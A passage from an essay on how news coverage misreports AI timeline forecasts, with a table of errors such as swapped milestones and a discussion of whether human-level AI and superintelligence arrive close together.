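| Various dates for various kinds of human-level AI | Dilmegani: the anticipated year of the singularity | Swapped the event, pooled different definitions, dropped the answer "never" |
| HLMI by 2047 and full automation of labor by 2116 | Dilmegani: 2047 | Left out half of the answers |
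| Amodei: powerful AI possibly as early as 2026, or much later | Popular Mechanics: singularity within three months | Swapped the event, dropped the qualification |
| Translated: machine translations as quick to correct as human ones by about 2030 | Singularity within seven years | Swapped the event |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence in 2027 in a scenario close to the most likely timing | *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*: a firm prediction of doom | Treated a scenario as a confident forecast |
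| Kokotajlo: AGI median of December 2030, revised from 2028 | Voss: AGI median of 2034, revised from 2027 | Swapped the event, reported the most likely year as a median, repeated an outdated forecast |

Substituting one milestone for another is the most common error in the table, but not always the most damaging. Articles about Kokotajlo's forecast distorted it more by confusing most likely years, medians and model outputs. That confusion would have made the change in his forecast look too large even if every article had named the right milestone.

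These cases show how articles misreport dates, but not how often. The AI Futures Project named five publications whose coverage it considered mistaken and did not count those whose coverage was accurate. Measuring the error rate would require comparing a random sample of articles about AI forecasts with their sources.

### When the two dates nearly coincide

People who expect a fast intelligence explosion have a good reason to speak of the two dates together. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that once AI can take over AI research, it can build better AI, which will soon be able to do all office work and then far more. He even counts an AI that can only automate AI research as a form of superintelligence.

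On this view, the gap between the dates is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Suppose the chance that human-level AI has arrived rises by 10 percentage points a year around its median date. If its arrival has a 90 percent chance of triggering a singularity one year later, the singularity's median date is about a year and a half after that of human-level AI. Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, so a headline that ignored the gap would not mislead readers much.

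Forecasters also blur the two dates by using different terms for the same thing. The AI Futures Project defines AGI so demandingly that others, including the economist Karthik Tadepalli in a reply to the group, call the same thing superintelligence. One journalist could report the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues as a forecast of AGI and another could report it as a forecast of superintelligence, and both would be describing the same event.

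*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, is worded fairly well. Its headline says that according to experts, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", and the summary adds that AI is speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop". The loop is the missing step between capable AI and an intelligence explosion, and "potentially" suitably marks it as uncertain. The headline is less precise, because "as soon as" could mean a chance of 5 percent or of 50. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the AI Futures Project's outlook, puts the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

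He also lists six things that people may mean by AI "timelines": the arrival of a system with particular abilities, its effect on the physical world, the moment when people are no longer involved in AI research, the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Someone who expects all six within a couple of years still has to say which one a date refers to, because different evidence would confirm each.

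This defense works only for forecasters who expect a fast explosion, and most of the people in AIMultiple's chart do not. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave only a 20 percent chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI. Presenting these researchers' dates as singularity dates credits them with a belief that they were asked about and mostly rejected. Dilmegani briefly argues for the link, saying that a machine with human-level thinking, superhuman speed and a near-perfect memory could improve itself. AIMultiple could reasonably publish its own singularity date on that basis if it also estimated how long the improvement would take.

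The main dispute is over whether the step is really so short. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as one more problem in AI research. If that is right, any sign that AI research is speeding up is also a sign that superintelligence is closer. But people who expect superintelligence much later usually reject that assumption. They think progress will have to wait for things outside AI research, such as data from other kinds of work, which automated researchers can't produce by running more experiments on their computers.

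METR's report on Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds about what comes afterward. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but further thought and new evidence have made him less comfortable with that position. He suspects some of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. He finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers will hold AI back, though he admits he hasn't thought about this enough to argue for it.
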